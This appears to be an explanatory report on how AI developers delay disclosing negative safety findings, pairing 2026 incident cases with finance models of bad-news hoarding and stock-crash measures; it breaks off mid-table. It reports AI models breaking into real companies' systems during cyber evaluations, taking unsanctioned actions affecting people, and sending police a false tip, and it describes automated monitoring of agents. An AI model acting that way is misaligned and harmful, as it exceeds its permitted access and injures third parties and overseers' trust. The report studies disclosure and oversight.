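# Delayed disclosure of negative safety findings by AI companies and its consequences

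## What counts as a negative safety finding, and the dates that measure delay

A negative safety finding is a test result, incident or safeguard failure that makes an AI system or its developer look less safe than outsiders believed. Disclosure is delayed when a company learns of such a finding and tells outsiders only later. The subject mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They test their own models, keep the logs of what the models do, and largely decide when to disclose what they find.

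Finance researchers who study ordinary companies believe that managers often knowingly withhold unfavourable information and let it accumulate, a practice known as bad-news hoarding. Eventually the managers can no longer withhold it, and it all comes out at once. The researchers therefore hypothesise that companies that hoard bad news have a higher crash risk, meaning the likelihood of a sudden, very large fall in one company's share price that the market as a whole does not explain. Testing this on AI developers requires establishing what each company knew and on which day.

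### How a developer learns of trouble and where it publishes

Developers use safety evaluations to test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in unwanted ways. A common kind in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the tester hides secret information on another machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Other evaluations place a model in a risk tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for biological and chemical risk, and a model reaches the second when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat.

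Evaluations miss some failures, so developers also monitor how their models behave in daily use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. Much of this monitoring is automated. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a model reviews tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents (AI systems that write and execute code with little supervision) and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes.

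A company sometimes learns of a negative finding from outsiders, and it then no longer has sole control over when the finding is disclosed. OpenAI lists user complaints, regulators and the press as sources, alongside its own monitoring and staff. Government testers are another source. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October.

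Developers publish safety findings mainly in system cards, which some companies call model cards. A system card comes out with a model and reports on its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it publishes a system card at each release, a risk report every three to six months, and standalone posts on model behaviour in between. This schedule can itself delay disclosure, because a finding made a week after a risk report may have to wait months for the next one unless someone decides it deserves its own post.

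In September 2026, OpenAI tried to reduce discretion in disclosure decisions with a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe its terms in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those involving other organisations, take longer. An OpenAI research lead told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

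### Three kinds of finding

An unfavourable evaluation result describes what a model can do or tends to do under test conditions. A test can produce one even if no one has been harmed, and usually nobody outside the company can notice it. If a developer's biology test puts a new model in a higher risk tier than expected, only the people who ran the test and those they told know.

An incident is something that happened at a particular time. The most common kind in this report is the misalignment incident, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In a post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes, OpenAI distinguished incidents from test results, writing that the field needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Developers had been publishing research on properties for years, but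 incidents are more awkward to disclose because they have a date and sometimes an injured party.

A safeguard failure is a fault in the company's own protections: the filters that block misuse, the controls on who may use a model, or the barriers around a test environment. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models over an alleged jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's security features). Two months earlier, members of a private online forum had reached a restricted Anthropic model through a system meant for outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. A safeguard can also be broken for months without anyone exploiting it, which leaves the company with a finding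 to disclose even though no incident has taken place.

The categories overlap. In the capture-the-flag cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a misconfiguration gave the test machines internet access (a safeguard failure), and the models then broke into real companies' systems (incidents).

Definitions of "incident" also vary, which affects what a company can be late in reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise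 the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A chatbot that helps a fraudster as instructed is therefore involved in an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, but not in a control incident. If an agent slips past its restrictions on a company's internal network, that is a control incident even if it could never have hurt anyone.

### Five dates and two lags

Any case has up to five dates.

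The event date is the day an evaluation finished or the first day a safeguard failed. For an incident that lasted weeks, it is the day of the earliest action.

The detection date is the day somebody at the company first recognised that something was wrong. This date can be unclear, because an engineer may notice an odd log entry weeks before a safety team confirms what it means. A company that wants to look prompt has a reason to quote the later date.

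Judgement is the day the company decides whether it is dealing with a bug, a research curiosity, a security breach or a critical safety incident. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, so this decision can determine whether a company must report. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode in which AI agents filled a German wiki fitted neither category cleanly.

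The notice date is the day the company tells the affected parties or the authorities. NIST, NSA and CISA treat telling affected parties, the government and the public as separate practices, and a company can do one without the others. Notice to a government can also vary in formality. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal notification of a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

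Publication is the day anyone can read about it.

The detection lag is the time from the event to its detection, and the disclosure lag is the time from detection to publication. Their sum is the total time the public did not know about the event.

Larch, an invented developer, is testing a model that has access to an email program. Larch's staff believe they have cut the program off from the outside world.

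| Date | What happens at Larch | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Event: the model emails a real supplier and asks for a password | 0 |
| 14 April | Detection: an engineer reading old logs finds the emails | 42 |
| 20 April | Judgement: the safety team classes the case as a misalignment incident | 48 |
| 24 April | Notice: Larch tells the supplier | 52 |
| 2 June | Publication: Larch posts an account on its website | 91 |

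Larch has a detection lag of 42 days and a disclosure lag of 49. A hypothetical competitor, Alder, has the same event on 3 March and the same publication on 2 June, but an engineer there spotted the emails on 5 March, so its detection lag is two days and its disclosure lag is 89. A newspaper reader sees 91 days of silence in both cases, but people at Alder knew for almost all of that time.

Public criticism tends to treat the two lags as one. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, identifies at least three clocks in that episode. Most of the delay was detection lag. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted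 the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic detected it in late September, told the police on 7 October and published two days later.

### Not knowing, not looking and not telling

Hoarding means knowingly withholding something, so a company cannot hoard a finding it does not know about. Buie-Moltz points out in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that organisations cannot disclose behaviour they never detect. So for the finance hypothesis, only the disclosure lag can contain hoarding. A long detection lag is evidence of a different problem, which may be just as bad for the people affected.

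A long gap between an incident and its discovery is often evidence that nobody looked. AI developers have unusually full records, often including a transcript of every step the model took, whereas a factory may have no record of when a part cracked. But the July 2026 cases show that transcripts help little if nobody reads them. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner knew about the open internet connection until a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The earliest of the break-ins dated from April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, concluded that the party that caused the harm had held the main evidence and had opened it only after an outside prompt.

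How widely a company searches also affects how long detection takes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered that it included a fourth break-in, from January. In response, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published the January case and the scan results on 9 September, so the detection lag was about seven months and the disclosure lag was a few weeks at most.

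Failures to look range from a company that never imagined the problem to one whose managers suspect what the logs contain and prefer not to find out. Choosing not to look protects those managers from the charge of hoarding findings but leaves the public no better informed. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from inside the company about whether anyone had raised a warning, whether an easy check was available, and whether anyone was responsible for running it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic similar questions in a letter, including whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The volume of material is also a weaker excuse now that developers can use models to scan millions of transcripts.

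A cluster of old incidents in a single announcement is weak evidence that a company hoarded bad news, unless the detection dates are also known. Hoarding would produce such a cluster, but so would a company looking for incidents for the first time. Anthropic's July post, for example, contained three incidents because one review had found all three within two days. Detection dates nearly always come from the company itself, and Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the accounts from both OpenAI and Anthropic were substantially self-reported.

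### Legitimate reasons to wait

Some of the disclosure lag is time a careful company would take anyway. It has to investigate, because a first reading of the logs may be wrong about what the model did or how many systems it reached. It may have to repair the fault before describing it, so that the description doesn't help attackers exploit it. It may also have to protect third parties. Under OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, the company reports flaws in other parties' software privately to the maintainers and by default avoids public bug trackers. In October 2026, Anthropic left out the names of affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

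These reasons mostly justify withholding details, and are much weaker grounds for concealing that anything happened. OpenAI's scheme reflects this difference. The company told Fried and Sabin that it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, while security and legal duties can delay the details. A company might also stay silent because it fears lawsuits, but this is a different sort of reason, since silence of that kind is what the hoarding hypothesis describes. Hoefer notes that a candid report on what failed, and when engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

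Suppose Larch's engineers finished investigating and closed off the email program on 12 May, and the supplier had no objection to publication. Investigation and repair then account for 28 of the 49 days of disclosure lag, although Larch could have posted a short notice sooner. If Larch has no other explanation for the remaining 21 days, they count as hoarding.

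## Why a company may hold bad news and then release it all at once

The economic theory of disclosure starts from the result that a company gains nothing by keeping quiet if outsiders assume the worst about any company that does. By this reasoning, Larch's 21 unexplained days of silence look pointless. Later models dropped one or another of the assumptions behind the result. Together they explain why companies withhold bad news and why it may then come out all at once, but they do not form a single theory. Verrecchia (2001) surveyed the field in *Essays on Disclosure* and found only a collection of stylised models that each examine a small part of the problem.

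### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

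Suppose buyers at first pay for an unlabelled box as if it held the average, 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 then do better by labelling theirs. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average, so buyers cut their offer to 25, and sellers with more than 25 start labelling too. The next offer is about 12, and offers keep falling until only empty boxes are unlabelled. Economists call this unraveling. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Smith makes the same argument about students who choose whether to disclose their grade averages.

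Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. In equilibrium (when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour), the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything that matters. Vague claims don't help him either, because a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard infers that it does not exceed the standard by much. Someone who read AI developers' statements this way would take "the model scored below our danger threshold" to mean that it scored just below.

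The result needs strong assumptions:

- The company cannot lie, because the law or a guarantee prevents it.
- The company can explain the information cheaply, and outsiders can check it cheaply.
- Outsiders know that the company has the information.
- Outsiders think through the company's reasons for staying silent.
- The company cares only about the price it gets now.

Safety evaluations often don't meet the requirement that claims be easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A company's claim that its model resists misuse is closer to the doctor's claim.

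Milgrom himself recognised two of the weak points. His model assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real outsiders seldom can, and that the salesman communicates at no cost. He also analysed a version in which the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that every unreported piece is no better than the worst reported one. Selective reporting can therefore persist even when readers are sceptical, if their time is limited.

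### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure costs the company something, for instance because competitors can use the information. According to Smith's slides, a company discloses only if its value minus that cost is at least what investors would pay for the shares of a silent company. The disclosure threshold is the company value at which these two amounts are equal.

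Suppose company values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with low values standing for bad findings, and disclosure costs c. If every company worth less than T stays silent, the silent companies are worth T/2 on average, so investors pay T/2 for them. A company worth exactly T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If disclosure costs 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent and investors pay 10 for them. A company worth 15 is then underpriced, but disclosing would leave it with only 5. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no company discloses.

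Investors in this model know that a silent company is withholding information. They have already marked down its shares, but the company still prefers silence to paying the cost of disclosure. Smith thinks the model fits well when managers clearly have the information, as when companies redact parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the company more. A developer should therefore find it easier to withhold an ambiguous safety evaluation than a clear one. Verrecchia's original model also assumes that investors dislike risk. *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides by Zhu, explains that these investors mark a silent company down further because its silence leaves them uncertain.

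A common criticism of the model, which Smith repeats, is that the cost of disclosure is the same however good or bad the news is. This seems clearly wrong for safety findings, since a company that discloses a trivial fault risks little, while one that discloses a serious break-in may face lawsuits. If the cost rises with severity, the companies with the worst findings have even more reason to stay silent than the model implies.

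### When outsiders do not know whether there is anything to tell

Larch's investors did not know that an engineer had found emails. Ronald Dye modeled this kind of uncertainty in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended his model in 1988. In the model, disclosure is free and truthful, but only some companies have information, and the others cannot prove that they have none. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot tell it from one that knows nothing.

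The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Values again run evenly from 0 to 100, and each company is informed with probability p. Let T be the price that investors pay for the shares of a silent company. An informed company discloses if it is worth more than T and stays silent if it is worth less. The silent companies are therefore a mixture:

- Uninformed companies make up 1 − p of all companies and are worth 50 on average.
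- Companies that withhold bad news make up p × T/100 of all companies and are worth T/2 on average.

Investors pay the average value of the mixture, so

T = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × T/100].

Multiplying out and writing t for T/100 gives a quadratic equation, pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. Its positive solution is

T = 100(√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

With p = 0.5, T is about 41. The steps that led silent companies to disclose in Grossman's market also begin here, but they soon stop. If investors start by paying 50 for a silent company, the informed companies worth less than 50 stay silent, which lowers the average value of silent companies to 41.7. Informed companies worth between 41.7 and 50 then disclose, and the average settles at 41.4. It cannot fall much further because most of the silent companies have no information to disclose, and investors will not pay less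 than the average silent company is worth.

| Chance that a company is informed (p) | Threshold, and price of a silent company (T) | Share of all companies withholding bad news | Share of silent companies withholding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.7 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 9% | 90% |

As p rises, silence becomes stronger evidence that a company is hiding something. When outsiders think that only half of companies test for a problem, about seven in ten silent companies have nothing to hide. When they think that nine in ten test, about two in three silent companies are hiding something, investors pay 24 for a silent company instead of 41, and companies with moderately bad news publish it. So anything that makes a developer's testing public knowledge, such as a published schedule of evaluations, should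 lead the developer to publish results it would otherwise withhold, even if nobody can force it to.

At first, though, more testing increases the share of all companies that withhold bad news. That share rises from 21% to 25% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.75, because more companies have something to withhold, and falls only after that. The threshold also depends on what outsiders believe. If a company always tests but investors think there is only an even chance that it did, it can hide anything worth less than 41. This case probably fits private monitoring of internal logs better than it fits a biology test that a company's own published rules require before every release.

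Withholding bad news lowers the price of honest companies. A company that knows nothing is worth 50 on average, but with p = 0.5 it sells for 41 because it cannot prove that it has nothing to withhold, and investors cannot tell it apart from companies that do.

Smith thinks the model suits pharmaceutical companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times outsiders can't predict. He is less convinced by its use for earnings forecasts, since a company nearly always knows something about its own earnings. He also notes that managers disclose more bad news than models of this type can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear litigation if they wait. The models leave out both motives because in them managers care only about the current share price.

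### Why these models produce no burst

The models of Verrecchia and Dye explain why a company withholds news, but each covers only one decision about one piece of news. Bad news therefore can't accumulate, and the models end before anyone learns what the companies withheld.

In Dye's market with p = 0.5, if someone revealed the truth about every silent company, the 29% that had been withholding news would fall by about 21 points on average, and the other 71% would rise by about 9. The total falls and rises must cancel out if investors priced the silence correctly. No company could fall by more than 41 points, and none would fall because of a backlog of bad news. The model would produce a burst of bad news only if news arrived repeatedly, managers kept adding to what they hid, and something made them stop hiding it.

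Managers who care mostly about this quarter's share price are likely to start a backlog of bad news. *Disclosing a Random Walk* (Kremer 2023) finds in a two-period model that the more weight a manager gives to the first period, the higher the threshold for disclosing news in that period, so the manager withholds more. A manager who cares only about the final period discloses the most in both periods.

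### Managers who absorb bad news until it costs too much

Most later research on crash risk relies on a mechanism from *R-Squared Around the World* (Jin and Myers, working paper 2004, journal article 2006). In this model, managers divert some of the company's cash to themselves. Shareholders could take over the company and dismiss the managers, but organising a takeover is costly, so they tolerate some diversion. The managers pay a dividend just large enough to prevent a takeover, then keep the remaining cash.

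The dividend depends on what shareholders believe the company earns. They can see the state of the economy and some of the company's own news, but only the managers see the rest. If the hidden news is good, the company earns more than shareholders think, and the managers keep the difference. If it is bad, the managers must still pay the dividend that shareholders expect, so they cover the shortfall themselves by diverting less money to themselves, cutting their own pay or even putting in their own money.

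Hidden bad luck is expensive for the managers because it tends to last. Suppose this year's hidden shortfall is S, a fraction φ of each year's shortfall carries over into the next, and the interest rate is r. If hidden news averages zero over the long run, covering the shortfall costs the managers S × (1 + r)/(1 + r − φ) in today's money. With φ = 0.9 and r = 10%, each $1 million of this year's shortfall costs them $5.5 million in total.

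Managers can escape this cost by giving up, but that also costs them. If giving up costs them $20 million, it becomes the cheaper choice once the hidden shortfall passes about $3.6 million a year. They may still hold on for a while, since their luck might improve. Jin and Myers argue that managers will give up if the bad news gets bad enough, and that everything they have hidden then comes out at once, but they do not calculate the best moment to give up.

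In their account, managers who give up might leave the company, or they might stay and pay to convince shareholders that the bad news is true, for example by letting credible auditors examine the books. Giving up could also mean that concealment has become so costly that managers can no longer keep the news from getting out.

The model only partly fits safety findings. In it, shareholders distrust bad news because managers would like to claim that the company is short of money and pay a smaller dividend, so an admission needs expensive proof. People are unlikely to suspect an AI developer of inventing a story that its AI model broke into other companies. A hidden incident also does not drain cash every month, and better luck cannot reverse an incident that has already happened, although the developer can repair a fault in its AI model before anyone notices. The idea that concealment gets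 harder over time carries over best, because as incidents accumulate, more employees and affected parties know about them and someone is more likely to talk.

Other models produce a similar release of bad news, but their managers don't pay to keep it secret. Habib, Jiang and Hasan (2016) describe two in their review, *Stock price crash risk*. In a model by Bleck and Liu, historical-cost accounting lets a manager keep a poor project going and collect pay before outsiders can judge it. In one by Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, managers whose pay depends on the share price keep investing in projects that lose money. In both, managers profit from concealment while it lasts, which may fit a company with a faulty product on the market better than Jin and Myers's model does.

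### A ten-month example

Three hypothetical companies each start with a share price of 100 and receive the same ten pieces of bad news, one a month. The first publishes each piece immediately, and the second publishes each piece two months late. The third hides everything until the backlog reaches 20 points, the most its managers will tolerate, and then publishes it all. For now, investors assume that silence means there is no bad news.

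| Month | Loss from new finding | Price, prompt company | Price, two months late | Price, hoarding company | Still hidden at hoarding company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 93 | 96 | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 13 |
| 7 | 1 | 86 | 89 | 100 | 14 |
| 8 | 3 | 83 | 87 | 100 | 17 |
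| 9 | 2 | 81 | 86 | 100 | 19 |
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 80 | 0 |

The prompt company and the hoarding company both end at 80, so hoarding has not changed the total loss. It has replaced ten falls of between 1 and 4 points with a single fall of 20. It has also moved the loss from one group of investors to another, because anyone who bought the hoarding company's shares in month nine paid 100 for something worth 81. If the price then falls by, say, another 5 points to 75 because the concealment has made investors distrust the company's other statements, hoarding has made shareholders as a whole worse off.

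The company that publishes two months late reaches 80 in month 12, and its largest monthly fall is 4 points, the same as the prompt company's. Jin and Myers make this point with an imaginary "saintly manager" who acts in shareholders' interest and takes exactly the pay he deserves. If he reports all news after a constant lag, the average amount of news per period does not change. Large jumps appear only if news builds up inside the company until the gap between price and true value reaches a critical size. A long disclosure lag therefore causes a crash only if it is longer for early findings than for late ones, so that they all come out together. The hoarding company holds the finding from month one for nine months and publishes the finding from month ten immediately.

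Investors who reasoned as in Dye's model would suspect that a silent company might be hiding bad news. If they believed in month nine that one silent company in four was hiding 19 points of bad news, they would pay about 95 for a share in any of them. The hoarding company's shares would then fall by about 15 points in month ten instead of 20, but silent companies with no bad news would also be marked down by about 5 points.

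### Outside news that sets off a cluster

Managers may also release bad news in response to events outside the company. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, extended Dye's idea to disclosure over time. In their model, investors do not know whether or when a company received information, and outside news relevant to the company's value arrives over time. The model implies that bad market news can trigger immediate disclosure, while good market news slows it.

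A company with mildly bad news has a reason to wait for the outside news. Suppose a finding fixes its true value at 43, and silent companies currently trade at 41. Disclosing now would gain it 2 points. But a report on the whole industry is due next month, and it will move the price of silent companies to either 52 or 30 with equal chances. If the report is good, the company stays silent and trades at 52. If it is bad, the company discloses and trades at 43. By waiting it gives up 2 points for a month in exchange for an even chance of gaining 9. (The numbers are only illustrative, since investors in the full model anticipate this waiting and adjust the price.)

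Many companies may be waiting for the same report. If the report is bad, their prices fall, and those whose own findings would justify more than the new, lower price all disclose at the same time. If it is good, they all stay silent, so no cluster forms. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Acharya writes that earnings warnings cluster within industries, that companies issue them sooner when markets are poor, and that good news does not cluster in this way.

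The model produces clustering only if companies could have disclosed before the outside news arrived. Smith's finding that the chance of disclosure does not depend on the average company value in Dye's one-period model, where values follow a bell curve, helps explain this condition. If everyone already knows the bad industry news, it lowers both the value of companies and the market price of those that stay silent by the same amount, so no more of them disclose than before. Clustering occurs only if companies have already been holding back in the hope of better news.

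The companies with the worst findings stay silent even after the others in such a cluster have disclosed theirs. A company whose finding puts its value at 20, for example, still does better by saying nothing, because silent companies are priced at 30.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company is releasing bad news it had held back or reporting something it has just learned. Anthropic's July 2026 announcement followed OpenAI's, which is consistent with the clustering model. But by Anthropic's account, the outside news led it to discover a problem it had not yet detected, and the model covers only delays in disclosing what a company already knows.

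### Predictions that could tell the models apart

| Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Unraveling | Companies publish the results of every test that outsiders know they ran, however bad |
| Costly disclosure | Companies withhold more where publishing costs them more, even if outsiders know that they have the results |
| Doubt about what the company knows | The better known a company's testing is, the worse the results it is willing to publish |
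| Absorbed bad news | More opaque companies have more crashes |
| Clustering | Bad announcements bunch together after bad outside news, and good announcements do not bunch after good outside news |

The two reasons for withholding are easier to separate when everyone knows that a developer finished a particular evaluation. If the result still doesn't appear, a cost of disclosure can explain the silence, but Dye's model cannot, because it depends on outsiders being unsure whether the company has a result.

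Jin and Myers also predict that another crash is very unlikely in the period after a crash, because the first one clears the backlog of hidden news. The risk then builds up again. If φ is no higher than about 0.9, the spread of hidden news returns to at least 90% of its usual level in fewer than ten periods. They also expect fewer crashes while the market and the company's own shares are doing well, provided that managers lose more by disclosing the hidden news when the company is worth more. Two equally opaque companies can have different crash rates if one has riskier business or its managers lose less by disclosing.

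A stock price crash is poor evidence that managers hoarded bad news, because other theories explain crashes without concealment. Habib and colleagues describe a model by Hong and Stein in which pessimistic investors know the bad news but cannot bet against the shares, so the price does not reflect it until optimistic investors start to sell. In another explanation, any large price movement makes investors think the shares are riskier, which deepens a fall and dampens a rise. *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk* (Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou, 2022) reports that crashes at US companies became more common in years when corporate opacity fell. Showing that managers hoarded bad news requires evidence of what they knew before the price fell.

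## What stock-market studies show about withheld bad news and price crashes

Finance researchers rarely have evidence of that kind, because no database records what managers knew. Instead, they look for signs of hoarding bad news in data available to outsiders, such as share prices, company accounts and the bets of investors who expect a fall. They have fairly good evidence that managers delay bad news on average. The evidence that these delays cause price crashes is weaker, and two recent reassessments have weakened it further.

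### Price reactions to good and bad news

Suppose a company has good news worth 10% of its share price. If its managers reveal enough of it early, through hints and briefings, to raise the price by 6%, the price rises by only about 4% on the day of the announcement. If they instead have bad news worth 10% and withhold all of it, the price falls by the full 10% on the day they announce it.

In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) measured how share prices reacted to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, after adjusting for movements in the overall market. They found that prices reacted more to bad news than to good news, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

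Stock prices can react more to bad news than to good news for reasons other than delay by managers. Companies tend to raise dividends often and by a little, and to cut them rarely and by a lot, so a cut may be bigger news. *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, credits Kothari and colleagues with ruling out four major competing explanations, but notes that their method assumes an efficient market, in which investors correctly value each announcement. If investors overreact to bad news, they could produce the same asymmetry without any delay by managers.

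The asymmetry between reactions to bad and good news shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stops companies from telling favoured investors something before they tell everyone. This is consistent with managers withholding bad news, but it may have more to do with how good news is released. Once managers can no longer leak good news privately, more of it arrives on the day of the announcement, so the market reacts more strongly to it. The gap then narrows even if managers hold bad news for as long as before.

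The test also can't separate bad news that managers withheld from bad news they had only just learned. If a manager discovers a problem on Monday and announces it on Tuesday, the stock still falls by the full amount. Kothari and colleagues showed only that good news reaches investors earlier than bad news, relative to the day of the announcement. They did not measure how long any company waited to disclose what it knew.

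Bao, Kim, Mian and Su (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, tried to infer what managers knew from short interest, the amount of a company's stock that short sellers have borrowed and sold in the hope of buying it back for less. Because short sellers tend to be well informed, they took unusually high short interest, after removing the part that other factors explain, as a sign that managers were holding unpublished bad news. Companies with more of this presumed bad news disclosed less, both in earnings guidance and in voluntary filings. The tendency was stronger where managers had more reason to prop up the share price.

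This is probably the best attempt to solve the central problem, but it assumes that managers know what short sellers suspect. A short seller may find a fault before the company does, in which case the company's silence doesn't mean it is withholding bad news.

### How researchers measure crash risk

Most of the literature studies crashes instead of announcements. Its measures start by removing the movements that a company shares with the whole market. For each company and year, researchers fit a regression of the company's return in week w, r(w), on the market's return m in that week, the two weeks before and the two weeks after:

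r(w) = α + β₁m(w−2) + β₂m(w−1) + β₃m(w) + β₄m(w+1) + β₅m(w+2) + ε(w)

The neighbouring weeks are there because some shares trade too seldom to react to market news at once. Andreou and colleagues also include the returns of the company's industry. The residual ε(w) is the part of the week's return that none of this explains, and the firm-specific weekly return is

W = ln(1 + ε).

If a company's shares fall by 10% in a week when the regression predicts a fall of 4%, then ε is −6% and W is about −6.2%. Taking the logarithm gives a fall and the rise that reverses it the same size. A price that halves and then doubles is back where it started, and the two moves are −0.69 and +0.69 in logarithms instead of −50% and +100%.

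The simplest measure asks whether the company had a crash week. Let μ be the mean of W over the year and σ its standard deviation, which measures how widely the weekly returns usually spread. A crash week is one in which

W < μ − 3.09σ.

Researchers set the crash threshold at 3.09 standard deviations below the mean because 0.1% of weeks would fall below it if weekly returns followed a normal distribution. A company with such returns would have at least one crash week in about 5% of years (1 − 0.999⁵²).

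The other two common measures use all the weeks in the year. The negative coefficient of skewness, NCSKEW, is large when the biggest deviations are falls. With n weeks in the year,

NCSKEW = −[n(n − 1)^(3/2) × ΣW³] ÷ [(n − 1)(n − 2) × (ΣW²)^(3/2)].

Cubing keeps the sign of each return and gives extreme weeks much more weight than ordinary ones. Because of the minus sign at the front, a higher number means more crash risk.

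Down-to-up volatility, DUVOL, sorts the weeks into those below the year's mean and those above it, and compares how violent the two groups are. If there are d down weeks and u up weeks,

DUVOL = ln{[(u − 1) × ΣW² over down weeks] ÷ [(d − 1) × ΣW² over up weeks]}.

The DUVOL formula does not cube returns, so one extreme week affects it less. Some researchers describe DUVOL as comparing standard deviations, which would give half the value of this formula.

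Four invented companies show how the measures behave. Each has 52 weeks of returns that average zero.

- The prompt company publishes all its news at once. It has 26 weeks of +2% and 26 weeks of −2%.
- The hoarding company receives the same news. In four weeks it hides bad news worth 4 points, so its price rises by 2% when it should have fallen by 2%. In a later week it releases all 16 hidden points on top of an ordinary 2% fall. It therefore has 30 weeks of +2%, 21 weeks of −2% and one week of −18%.
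- The third company hides nothing, but its only factory burns down. Its weekly returns happen to match the hoarding company's exactly.
- The fourth company develops drugs and hides nothing. One trial fails and another succeeds, so it has one week of −18%, one of +18%, and 25 each of +2% and −2%.

With returns measured in percent, the hoarding company's squared returns add up to 528 and its cubed returns to −5,760. Its standard deviation is √(528/51), or 3.2%, so its crash line is −9.9%.

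| Company | Crash line | Worst week | Crash week? | NCSKEW | DUVOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −6.2% | −2% | No | 0 | 0 |
| Hoarding | −9.9% | −18% | Yes | 3.5 | 1.5 |
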